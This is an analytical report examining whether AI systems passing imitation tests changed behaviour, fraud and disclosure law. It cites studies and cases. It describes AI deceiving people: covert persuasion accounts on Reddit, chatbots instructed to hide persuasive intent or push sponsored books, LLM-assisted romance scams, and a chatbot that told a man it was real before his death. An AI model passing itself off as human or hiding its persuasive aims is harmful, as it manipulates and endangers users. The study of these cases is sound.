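At the end of March 2025, Jones and Bergen released a preprint in which interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person nearly three times out of four. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would switch the model off for outside developers on 14 July. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives as the reason that the newer GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many key capabilities, at much lower cost and with less delay. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the tasks on a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 38% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 kept a small lead on some academic tests, such as one of graduate-level science questions (69.5% against 66.3%).

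OpenAI wrote that developers had liked GPT-4.5's humour and nuance, and promised to carry those qualities into later models. The company therefore saw some value in qualities that may well help a model to pass, though not enough to keep paying for the model. GPT-4.5 remained available to paying ChatGPT customers as an option in the settings. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it was among the older models with "limited usage" that the company retired that summer.

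This is good evidence that passing an imitation test didn't drive sales of GPT-4.5. It is weaker evidence that nobody wanted a machine that could pass, because GPT-4.5 was expensive and GPT-5 later passed with the same persona prompt.

ChatGPT spread while telling people that it was a machine. For much of 2024 and 2025, its default model was GPT-4o, which without a persona prompt did no better than ELIZA in the imitation test. In ChatGPT, the model didn't even have instructions to pose as a human. Hundreds of millions of people were therefore using a system that would have failed the test in the form they used. Tyler Cowen, an economist and host of *Conversations with Tyler*, told Altman that he and his wife had used GPT-5 to find nearly every hotel and meal on a trip through France and Spain. Altman replied that users often named ChatGPT as the product they trusted most from any big technology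 company. He offered no figures and found this odd, given how many mistakes the system used to make.

People also became attached to chatbots that they knew to be artificial. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after some paying users objected. When OpenAI (2026) permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, it explained that these users had said they needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's conversational style. Replika, an app marketed as an AI companion, restricted erotic conversation in 2023, and some users described the change as losing a partner, although they knew Replika was not a person.

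Knowing that they are talking to a chatbot puts some people off. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* describes a small trial of a chatbot for coping with stress. One participant wrote that "the fact that it was a chatbot made it annoying". Another could tell that it was a bot but still felt that it was trying to be understanding.

These reactions have changed how OpenAI behaves. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. That October it adjusted GPT-5 to recognise users in distress. It also extended its written rules for its models to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section to discourage language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. These changes are social impact in the sense used here, but they dealt with the ELIZA effect, which Weizenbaum had seen in a secretary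 who knew she was typing to a program. None of them dealt with users who took the chatbot for a human.

In *AI Passed the Turing Test. What Does That Mean?*, written for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2025) argues that the pass had consequences. Sexton says human-like AI has become a regulatory concern, partly because of risks to mental health. Those risks are serious, but they exist whether or not a system passes the test, since a user can become dependent on a companion that displays a daily reminder that it is software.

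### What changes when people know

If passing for human affects how people behave, they should act differently once they know they are dealing with a machine. Experimenters can test this by telling some people and not others. The difference in behaviour between the two groups measures the effect of concealment in that setting.

The largest gap was in telephone sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, which would put it at about the level of an inexperienced worker. Customers who knew were curt and rated the same chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

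The sales calls were highly structured, so the machine only had to keep up a narrow conversation, which it did years before GPT-4.5. The experiment also varied when the disclosure came, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. A late disclosure hurt sales less than an early one. Disclosure also did less damage when customers had previous experience with AI, so the penalty may have shrunk since 2019 as more people have used chatbots.

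A newer field experiment found that disclosure had a much smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports on a Chinese freight platform whose voice chatbot calls truck drivers to offer them loads. Among 11,000 drivers, disclosure cut response rates by about 11%. This figure measures responses, whereas the earlier one measures purchases. Still, a smaller effect makes sense here, because a driver who wants work has reason to listen to whoever is offering it, while someone who gets a sales call may want a reason to hang up.

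Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, separated the effect of the machine from the effect of the label. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect while the other cooperates. Half of the participants played against a person and half against a learning algorithm. The experimenters told some of each group the truth and lied to the rest:

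| The partner really was | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| a human | 170 people | 180 people |
| a bot | 160 people | 188 people |

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, whatever they believed about their partner. The bots' algorithm rewarded cooperation, let occasional lapses pass and punished long runs of defection more consistently than human players do. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner labeled a bot. Bots therefore did better than real humans when they posed as human and worse when people knew they were bots, at least until cooperation between humans had decayed late in the game.

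The label made no significant difference in the first round. By the second and third rounds it did make a difference, even after accounting for the partner's earlier moves, and the effect remained after fifty rounds of good behaviour. The experimenters told another 190 people that, according to the data, they would do better if they treated the bot as a human. The advice had no noticeable effect on how those people behaved. Not following it reduced their earnings, since players who cooperated more also tended to earn more.

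In this experiment, an experimenter told people the bot was human, so it did not have to convince them through conversation. The ten points therefore measure how believing they are facing a human affects people's behavior, not how easily a machine can create that belief.

Results on persuasion are less uniform. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers ran four preregistered experiments that matched people live with either an AI or a human persuader. To keep the human persuaders from using AI text, the software disabled copying and pasting and blocked them from typing while they waited for a reply. The AI was more persuasive, but because people weren't told which kind of partner they had, its advantage could come from better arguments, from people's assumptions about who was writing, or from both.

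Other work suggests that AI persuades people mostly through its arguments. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Nearly all of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by almost ten points on average, and the label made no significant difference. A single message is an easier case for a machine than a long exchange, but Costello and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that people who knowingly debated a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they held came away believing it about 20% less.

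Whether people know what a chatbot is trying to do may matter more than whether they know it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment that separates the two. British participants gave their view on one of 60 policy positions, exchanged two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for it, and gave their view again. One group saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. Another saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions on it, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and its orders to hide that it was persuading anyone. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. No imitation test measures whether a chatbot hides its intent, which it could do even while truthfully saying that it is an AI.

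In a shopping experiment, language models also influenced people without pretending to be human. The 2,012 participants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) chose books either through ordinary search or with help from one of five leading models, some of which had instructions to promote sponsored titles. Participants had no way to see those instructions. Moving the sponsored books from a search page into a chat had little effect, but having the model argue for them had an effect about ten times as large. When the researchers then explained what the system had been doing, the share of participants who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

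With empathy, the label matters again, but mostly for how people rate a reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people generally found AI replies more supportive than human ones, but felt less heard when they believed that an AI had replied. When all replies were accurately labelled, people felt equally heard by both, because the AI's better replies roughly offset the negative effect of the AI label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* summarises another study, in which every reply came from an AI and only the labels varied. People rated replies with a human label as more empathetic, but gave even those lower ratings if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit them.

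In an earlier experiment, however, people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited about equally whether they believed they were talking to a person or a chatbot. But when people can choose, they tend to pick human empathy, even though they rate the AI's higher. A companion service might therefore gain customers by hiding that it is an AI, although the popular ones grew without doing so.

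Concealing that a system is a machine can matter a great deal when people are deciding whether to deal with someone at all, as in a sales call. It seems to matter much less once they are reading an argument or have chosen to use a chatbot. This generalises from a handful of experiments, most of which measured different outcomes, and the sales result in particular needs repeating with current systems and customers.

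### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

The best-documented covert use outside a laboratory was an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran it between November 2024 and March 2025. On the forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind, which gives researchers a convenient measure of persuasion.

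The team used language models, including GPT-4o and the same LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen tested, to write more than 1,700 comments from accounts that looked like ordinary members'. Some comments claimed personal experience, including ones written as a male survivor of statutory rape, a counsellor for abuse victims and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, the team used a second model to estimate the target's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and tailored the comment to those estimates. Members did not know about the experiment until the forum's moderators told them in April 2025.

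In their draft, the researchers reported success rates of about 18% for personalised comments, 17% for generic ones and 9% for a model trained to write like the forum's successful members, compared with a human baseline of about 3%. They also wrote that no member had said they suspected the accounts were AI. If so, the accounts passed for human for months among people who had no reason to look for a machine, much as MGonz did for an hour and a half in 1989.

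The sixfold advantage deserves more caution. The human baseline didn't come from random assignment, and it includes people who commented quickly without much hope of earning a delta. The team withdrew the draft before any journal reviewed it. The experiment also had no openly artificial accounts, so we can't tell how much of the persuasion depended on the deceit and how much on fluent, patient argument. Passing for human also let the accounts take part, since the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments and users would have received an openly artificial account very differently.

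The consequences are easier to establish than the success rates. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish. In May 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the company would start using outside services to confirm that some users were human. He also cited new legal requirements, so the experiment was not the only reason for the change. It is still one of the clearest cases of an institution changing its conduct in response to machines passing for human.

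### Fraud

Ben Bergen told UC San Diego that he worries about people using bots "to persuade people to share their social security numbers", to win votes and to sell products. Of these concerns, fraud has the most evidence behind it. In a romance scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone online, often for weeks, and then asks for money or recommends a fake investment. The work is almost all typing, and criminal groups have forced thousands of trafficked people to do it.

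For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations. They found language models already in wide use there, and estimated that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that a model could take over. They also ran a small blinded experiment in which volunteers texted for a week with what they took to be people. At the end, 46% complied with the language model's request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The request was harmless, and volunteers in a study are more trusting than most strangers. Even so, the experiment comes closer to the feared harm than any imitation test does, because it measures whether people comply after a week of contact, with no warning that one of their contacts is a machine.

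Official figures can't yet confirm the harm. These are the losses that Americans reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center:

| Year | Romance and confidence fraud | Investment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $956 million | $1.46 billion |
| 2022 | $736 million | $3.31 billion |
| 2023 | $653 million | $4.57 billion |
| 2024 | $672 million | $6.57 billion |

The fall in romance fraud losses in the first column and the rise in investment losses in the second are not reliable evidence of the effect of language models. Many scams that begin as a courtship now end in a fake cryptocurrency account, and a victim may report them under either heading. Investment losses more than doubled between 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022. The categories also don't record whether a person or a program wrote the messages, and victims usually can't tell.

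A scam worker may also have a model draft or translate each message and then send it personally. The victim is then dealing with both a human and a machine, so an imitation test's usual verdict of one or the other doesn't fit.

Researchers have documented that scammers use these systems and that people in an experiment complied with one more often than with humans. How much more money people have lost as a result is unknown. There is less evidence for other feared harms. Jones and Bergen warn of "counterfeit people", a phrase they borrow for systems that imitate humans well enough to stand in for friends or partners. Such systems might crowd out real relationships, give their owners influence over users, and lower the value of human contact, as forged notes debase a currency. These worries are reasonable, and Jones and Bergen's experiments show that the imitation works in short chats, but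 the experiments didn't measure any of these harms.

### Do people now say that machines think?

Turing's second forecast was that by the year 2000 one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He was wrong about the date, but his forecast looks more accurate now, at least about how people use the word. OpenAI writes without qualification that computers can "converse and think about hard problems". It has sold models with names such as GPT-5 Thinking and lets users choose how long one of them should think. Product names are advertising, but customers seem to have accepted this use of "think".

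A transcript from The Singju Post (2025) shows the limits of people's acceptance that machines can think. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson told Sam Altman that AI systems seemed able to reason and make independent judgments, and asked whether they were alive. Altman did not dispute the claim about reasoning, but he said the systems were not alive and did not even seem alive, because they do nothing until someone asks. The exchange would have been strange in 1950, though it is only one conversation between two people with commercial interests.

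Surveys have mostly asked about consciousness or sentience, a different matter from thinking, since one can imagine a machine that reasons and feels nothing. The answers depend heavily on the question:

- Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate on a sliding scale how far ChatGPT was capable of having experiences. About two thirds gave it more than the lowest possible score.
- In a larger US survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, about one adult in five said in 2023 that some existing AI was sentient.
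- Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked for probabilities. The median member of the US public put the chance that an AI with subjective experience existed by 2024 at 5%, and the median AI researcher put it at 1%.

The first figure makes belief look more common than the other two do because it counts everyone who wouldn't rule the idea out. Together, the figures suggest that a minority of Americans think machines already have feelings and that many more are unsure. This is not the change in "educated opinion" that Turing expected. At the London meeting in October 2025, speakers still objected that language models merely predict words, so anyone there who talked of machines thinking could expect to be contradicted.

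These surveys also can't show an effect of the pass, because they all predate it. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute subjective experience to it. Using ChatGPT may encourage this belief, or people already inclined to believe it may enjoy the product more. In either case, the belief was associated with using a chatbot that identifies itself as a chatbot.

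### Why the effect of a pass is hard to isolate

Much of the difficulty in answering this question comes from treating a pass as a single event. The published pass has a date, March 2025 for the preprint and May 2026 for the journal, but the ability to pass spread gradually and was available to anyone with a good model and some skill at writing prompts. The Zurich team began posting in November 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, and scammers didn't need a psychology experiment to know that their messages were convincing. The published result therefore can't have caused these uses, though the ability it measured probably made them possible.

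A demonstration can affect public debate more than a test result. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that booked restaurant tables by telephone and put "um" and "ah" into its speech. As Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recount, critics called it deceitful or horrifying and demanded that such systems identify themselves as machines at the start of a call. Duplex could handle only a few kinds of errand and would have failed any open imitation test, but it provoked a louder argument about disclosure than GPT-4.5 did, probably because people could imagine receiving one of its calls.

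Effects may also arrive late. OpenAI's statement that not much had changed came seven months after the preprint. Firms take longer than that to redesign a call centre, and courts and police take longer still to learn to recognise a new kind of fraud. In the same post, OpenAI forecast that day-to-day life would still feel "surprisingly constant" over the next few years, even as the systems improved rapidly. If that is right, we would expect little visible change early on, whether or not passing matters in the end.

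Some effects may never be counted. People who don't discover that they were talking to a machine don't report it. Cameron Jones concluded from his experiments that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. Anyone who takes this advice will sometimes doubt a real person, and fraud reports and lists of ChatGPT users don't capture that effect.

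## Did passing for human change the law?

Several governments now require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. These disclosure rules forbid the deception that imitation tests reward, but most began as bills written before any machine had passed a controlled test. Their drafters were thinking of election propaganda, fake followers and, later, the deaths of teenagers.

### Red flags and counterfeit people

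In 1865 the British parliament required someone to walk ahead of every motor vehicle with a red flag. *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposed a similar rule for AI, the "Turing Red Flag law". Designers would have to make an autonomous system hard to mistake for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. For example, a car dealer's bot would have to disclose to a buyer's bot that it was not human.

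Walsh argued partly from imitation tests, citing Turing's forecast, Weizenbaum's secretary and the chatbots that fooled Loebner judges as signs that machines would soon pass for people in everyday life. But the article's longest example is the self-driving car, which nobody would test through conversation. Walsh wanted drivers to know, for instance, that the car ahead in fog has radar and is unlikely to brake suddenly. Walsh also discussed poker bots, which never tire, and Siri, which in 2015 gave a noncommittal answer when asked if it was a computer. In most of these examples, people need to know how the other party will behave, and a convincing human manner is only one thing that can mislead them.

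Walsh admitted that the law would cause problems for anyone running a Turing test, and expected researchers to move to tests of explicit skills. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), which proposes that machines should also have to recognise intelligent conversation, suggests exempting machines from such a law while researchers test them.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, brought the idea to a wider public in a September 2017 New York Times article, reprinted in The Community Voice as *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The second of its three rules is that an AI system must clearly disclose that it is not human. Etzioni's main example was Jill Watson, a program that worked as a teaching assistant on an online course at Georgia Tech in 2016 and fooled students into thinking it was human. Like the student who argued with MGonz, they had no reason to suspect a machine,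 and nobody asked them to judge whether it was human. Etzioni's other examples were a Twitter bot that parodied Donald Trump and a fake video of Barack Obama, neither of which had to hold a conversation. A later article by Etzioni, *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, repeats the rule and cites Walsh, but its main reason for the rule is political bots that spread propaganda.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went much further in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023). He wanted the law to treat AI that passes for human like forged money, and to ban both making counterfeit people and "passing along" those that others had made. Companies would be strictly liable, so a court would not need proof of negligence or bad intent, and executives could face life in prison.

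Dennett's technical remedy also came from banknotes. Most currencies carry a pattern called the EURion constellation, and many scanners will not copy anything that contains it. Under his proposal, AI companies would put a similar mark in their systems' output, and phones and computers would warn users when they detected it. The analogy is weakest for text, the medium of the imitation test. Removing the pattern from a banknote makes the forgery worse, but someone can weaken or remove the mark in a message by rewording it, without spoiling the message.

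Dennett also blamed Turing, saying that the "innocent proposal" of 1950 led to a richly funded industry that makes products to trick people. This claim has little historical support, since the contests led to few products and ChatGPT spread without posing as a human.

Dennett cited no test result, but one may have influenced him. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that some of Dennett's unease came from DigiDan, a project by Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel. They and a colleague trained a language model on Dennett's writings and asked people to pick his real answer to a question from a list that also had four machine-written ones. Experts on Dennett's work picked correctly about half the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The suggestion is speculation based on Dennett's memoir, but it is the closest connection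 between an imitation test and any of the three proposals.

Readers of the philosophy blog post *Dennett on AI*, at Daily Nous, saw a tension with Dennett's earlier work. Dennett had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict its behavior. On that view a good chatbot might have some real beliefs, so one reader asked what principled objection to it remained. Another replied that Dennett was complaining about counterfeit people, not counterfeit beliefs. The reply is sound, and it applies to disclosure rules in general, because a government can require machines to identify themselves without deciding whether they think.

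The demand for a ban has since reached international politics. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. The call itself doesn't mention impersonation, but the organisers' list of possible limits includes AI that makes users believe they are dealing with a human.

### Two days in May 2018

In *Google Duplex*, Leviathan and Matias (2018) announced Google's telephone assistant on 8 May as a step towards natural conversation with computers. On stage, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of the assistant calling a hair salon and a restaurant. Meyer (2018) reports in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* that the people who answered apparently had no idea the caller was a machine. In one of the most widely quoted protests, the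 sociologist Zeynep Tufekci objected to both the deception and the audience's cheering.

Google's engineers initially said they wanted to be clear about "the intent of the call", according to NZ Herald. That would have told a salon that someone wanted a haircut, but not that the caller was software. On 10 May, Google said it was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in". When a reporter asked whether this was a response to the protest, a spokesperson pointed back to the statement, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*. The timing makes a connection to the protest very likely.

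Google kept its promise at least in later demonstrations for journalists. Silicon UK's *Google's Duplex Now Identifies Itself As A Robot* (2018) reports that the assistant identified itself and told people it was recording the call. Google denied adding the "ums" and "ahs" to trick anyone, and explained that earlier tests had failed. Google had changed its plans out of embarrassment within two days, before any law required it to.

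### A bill that began with wine

California was already working on a disclosure rule when Google demonstrated Duplex. CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018), a collection of the bill's successive texts and the committees' analyses, makes it possible to compare the two:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 February 2018 | Senator Bob Hertzberg introduces Senate Bill 1001, a minor measure on when shops may return wine |
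| 14 March | Hertzberg replaces the whole text with a rule on bots |
| 24 April | The Senate Judiciary Committee approves the bill with a new definition of "bot" |
| **8 May** | **Google demonstrates Duplex** |
| **10 May** | **Google promises disclosure** |
| 30 May | The Senate passes the bill, 26–10 |
| 21 June | The Assembly limits the bill to deception about sales and votes |
| 28 September | The governor signs it |
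| 1 July 2019 | The law takes effect |

Duplex therefore can't have prompted the bill. It could have influenced the votes that followed, but the committees' analyses don't mention it. CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead in California Legislature but Not Without Opposition* (2018) reports that in late June, six weeks after the demonstration, supporters were still citing the use of bots during the 2016 election and after school shootings.

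Amendments also moved the bill away from cases like Duplex. The March text required a spoken disclosure at the start of any audio communication, but the Assembly deleted that clause in June, along with other detailed instructions. The final law covers only automated online accounts, so it probably doesn't cover a telephone call to a hair salon.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) sets out the evidence that legislators did use. Researchers had estimated that up to 15% of Twitter accounts, about 48 million, were bots. The company Devumi had about 3.5 million automated accounts and sold followers to more than 200,000 customers. At least 55,000 of its accounts used the names, pictures or other details of real people. Before the 2016 election, pro-Trump bots had outnumbered pro-Clinton bots five to one.

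Few of these bots could have passed an imitation test, and few needed to, because they worked by following, liking and reposting. The committee quoted a description of the election bots as basic programs with "rudimentary communication skills". The 20 busiest accounts in that study averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day, nearly one a minute, so anyone who checked the count would have suspected a machine. The bots had influence because there were so many of them and because people rarely look closely at who is behind a "like".

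The printed analyses don't mention Turing's test, but the March text came close to writing one into law. It defined a bot as software that imitates a person so well that "a reasonable natural person is unable to discern its artificial identity". Under that definition, a clumsy program that fooled nobody would not have counted as a bot, however many fake followers it supplied. Opponents complained that the definition was too broad for other reasons, and Hertzberg replaced it in April. The final definition depends on whether a person is responsible for substantially all of an account's actions or posts, so an account can count as a bot without fooling anyone.

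The other large changes came from worries about free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the bill would silence parody and art made with bots. It also predicted that platforms would demand identification from people whom trolls had reported as bots. The May definition covered accounts that imitate a "natural person", so it might have applied to someone who scheduled tweets in advance but missed a Russian-run account that posed as the Tennessee Republicans.

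Committee staff responded by proposing to narrow the bill to bots that deceive people about the content of a message in order to sell something or sway a vote, because courts protect fraud less than other speech. They also changed "natural person" to "person", because a bot can pose as a company as easily as it can pose as a human. The Assembly removed the duty on platforms to investigate reported bots within 72 hours. EFF celebrated the removal as a victory because it thought the duty would likely be used for censorship.

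To break the final law, someone has to meet all of these conditions:

1. They use an automated account to interact online with a person in California.
2. They intend to mislead that person about the account's artificial identity.
3. They do so in order to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication.
4. They want to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote in an election.

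Anyone who clearly discloses a bot is not liable under this law, though other laws may still apply. An imitation test doesn't violate it, so researchers need no exemption. The undisclosed accounts that the Zurich team ran on Reddit would probably also have been legal under it, even if Californians read their posts, because the team was trying to change opinions and had nothing to sell. A companion app designed only to keep its user talking is a harder case, since longer conversations may lead to a subscription.

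Lawyers disagree about which bots the law covers. According to an article published by ABTL (2019), a business trial lawyers' association, it applies only to social media platforms with at least 10 million users, which would leave out bots on shops' own websites. Sampson and Van Eecke, in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*, report that people generally take it to include any customer-service bot. The law's text supports the broader reading. It defines "online" as any public-facing website or application, and the 10 million figure is part of the definition of "online platform", a term the law uses only to exempt platforms' service providers from any duty.

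### Europe, and the laws on companions

The European Union took up the idea next. A group of experts advising the European Commission wrote in 2019 that AI systems should not present themselves to users as human, and in April 2021 the Commission included a disclosure duty in its proposed AI Act. Article 50 of the final 2024 Act requires companies to design systems that talk directly to people so that users learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious to someone reasonably well informed and observant. The Act's preamble gives risks of "impersonation or deception" as the reason.

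Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would delay much of the Act, mainly its rules for high-risk systems. The proposal would also have given providers of existing image and text generators until February 2027 to mark their output as artificial. It did not change the date from which people must be told that they are talking to a chatbot.

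American legislators then turned to AI companions, apps that act as a friend or partner. They most often discussed the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who became infatuated with a chatbot on Character.AI and took his own life in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024 and later spoke in favour of California's Senate Bill 243, which Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025 and the governor signed that October.

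New York passed its own law on AI companions in May 2025, as part of the state budget. Both laws require disclosure and a plan for users who express thoughts of suicide. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for "humanlike" interactive services that would require disclosure and measures against emotional dependence.

| Rule | Duty to disclose | Date | Main exemptions | Penalty |
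|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Disclose a bot used to deceive people about a sale or vote | In force 1 July 2019 | Service providers of online platforms | None of its own |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026, as adopted | Where it is obvious; some police uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York companion law | Notice at the start, and every three hours of continued use | In force 5 November 2025 | Customer service, workplace tools | Up to $15,000 a day |
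| California SB 243 | Notice if a reasonable person would think the companion human; reminders every three hours for known minors | In force 1 January 2026 | Customer service, many game characters, simple voice assistants | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| China, draft measures | Prominent notice, and a reminder after two hours of continuous use | Draft of December 2025 | Services not offered to the public in mainland China | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

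Maine also passed a disclosure law in 2025, for businesses whose chatbots might make a reasonable consumer think they were dealing with a human.

Maine's law and SB 243 both depend on whether a reasonable person would take the machine for a human, reviving an idea that California dropped in 2018. The EU's exemption for obvious cases works in a similar way. Judges in an imitation test answer much the same question, so the results could serve as evidence. Given GPT-4.5's win rate with a persona prompt, a company that gave its companion chatbot a similar prompt would struggle to argue that the chatbot could not mislead a reasonable person.

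A test result would not settle the legal question, though, because a test measures how often actual people mistake an AI for a human, while a court asks what a reasonable person would notice in the circumstances, including the name of the app, the label on the screen and whatever the user agreed to when signing up. GPT-4.5 is obviously an AI inside ChatGPT but not in a dating app under a false name, so a single win rate can't describe both cases. The New York law avoids the question by requiring the notice whether or not anyone might be fooled.

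### Did the pass create a new concern?

Sexton wrote in October 2025 that a key consequence of the pass was the emergence of human-like AI as "a category of regulatory concern". The dates and the drafters' reasons can be set against that claim:

| Rule | First proposed | What its drafters or supporters cited | Imitation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | March 2018 | Election bots, fake followers, fraud | None in the committees' analyses |
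| EU AI Act, Article 50 | April 2021 | Impersonation and deception | None in the Act |
| New York companion law | January 2025 | Suicide and self-harm | None in the law |
| California SB 243 | January 2025 | Deaths of minors, above all Setzer's | None in the law |
| China, draft measures | December 2025 | Emotional dependence, harm to minors and older people | None in the draft |

Four of the five rules were already law or before legislators when Jones and Bergen's preprint came out in March 2025, so the pass it reported can't have prompted them. It might have helped a pending bill become law, but the reasons in the table don't suggest that. The fifth rule, the Chinese draft, came after Sexton's memo.

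Sexton is right that the category exists. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its "human-like responses", and the Chinese draft's title includes the same idea. One could also defend the memo by arguing that the fluency that lets a model pass a test also makes a companion absorbing, so the pass and the laws share a cause. That is plausible, but the pass would then be an effect of fluency rather than a cause of the laws. Setzer died more than a year before the preprint, while using an older system.

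The deaths Sexton describes also differ in what the person believed. According to the New York Times, Setzer knew that the chatbot wasn't a real person, and users saw a reminder above every chat that the characters made things up. Garcia's lawsuit nevertheless accused the company of designing its chatbots to pose as real people, including a licensed psychotherapist. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor from New Jersey, died on the way to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that had given him a made-up address in New York. Reuters reported that the chatbot had repeatedly told him it was real. His case is much closer to a failed imitation test than Setzer's, and a disclosure rule might have helped him if he had understood the notice and believed it over the chatbot's assurances.

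Sexton's memo partly allows for this difference by adding a "Garland Test", named after the director of the film *Ex Machina*, for whether people can know that they are talking to an AI and still believe that it is conscious. Most of the harms in the memo fit this test better than Turing's. This reaction resembles the ELIZA effect, and none of the experiments on passing for human measured it.

The memo's remedy gives little weight to passing for human. Sexton proposes age ratings for chatbots, like those for video games, and includes a sample scheme drafted with ChatGPT. A reviewer scores a chatbot from 0 to 3 in ten areas, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, for a maximum of 60 points. Sexual content, self-harm and hate have a weight of 3, while "Realism & anthropomorphism" has a weight of 1. A chatbot that was as human-like as possible but scored zero in every other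 area would get 3 points. The scheme rates anything up to 4 as suitable for everyone, so this chatbot would need no parental block. Sexton says that experts would need to revise the scheme.

Future amendments might offer better support for Sexton's claim. In 2025 California's legislators considered a bill to update SB 1001. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) identifies deceptive influence on commerce and politics as the main worry in 2018, and adds that generative AI has since led to a proliferation of bots. This argument is based on what the technology can now do, so an imitation test could provide numbers to support it.

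### Who enforces the rules?

SB 1001 has been in force the longest, but it has produced no well-known prosecution and there is little sign of much effect. It sets no penalty, so prosecutors would have to rely on California's general law against unfair competition, which covers any unlawful business practice and lets a court order a company to stop. If a bot's message amounts to false advertising, the company can also be fined up to $2,500 per violation. The Assembly's appropriations committee expected the state's Department of Justice to spend only tens of thousands of dollars on investigating and prosecuting violations, according to analyses collected by CalMatters, which would not pay for many cases.

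The law's requirements also make it hard to enforce. A prosecutor has to show that an account was automated and that its owner meant both to hide this and to deceive people about what the account posted. The Senate Judiciary Committee had warned in April 2018 that finding the bots would be difficult, because methods of deception and detection keep overtaking each other. Companies also have a motive not to disclose their bots, at least in sales, where disclosure eliminated most purchases in an experiment at one firm.

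The companion laws have stronger penalties but a short track record. When New York's took effect in November 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to remind companion companies of their duties. California relies on users to sue, which lets injured families go to court but does less for people who never learn that they were talking to a machine.

So far, lawsuits over harm have changed what companies do more than disclosure rules have. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, the issue that had shaped SB 1001. That October, Character.AI announced that it would stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. The ban goes much further than a notice every three hours, and it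 also applies to teenagers who know they are talking to software.

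## How do AI safety frameworks set capability thresholds today?

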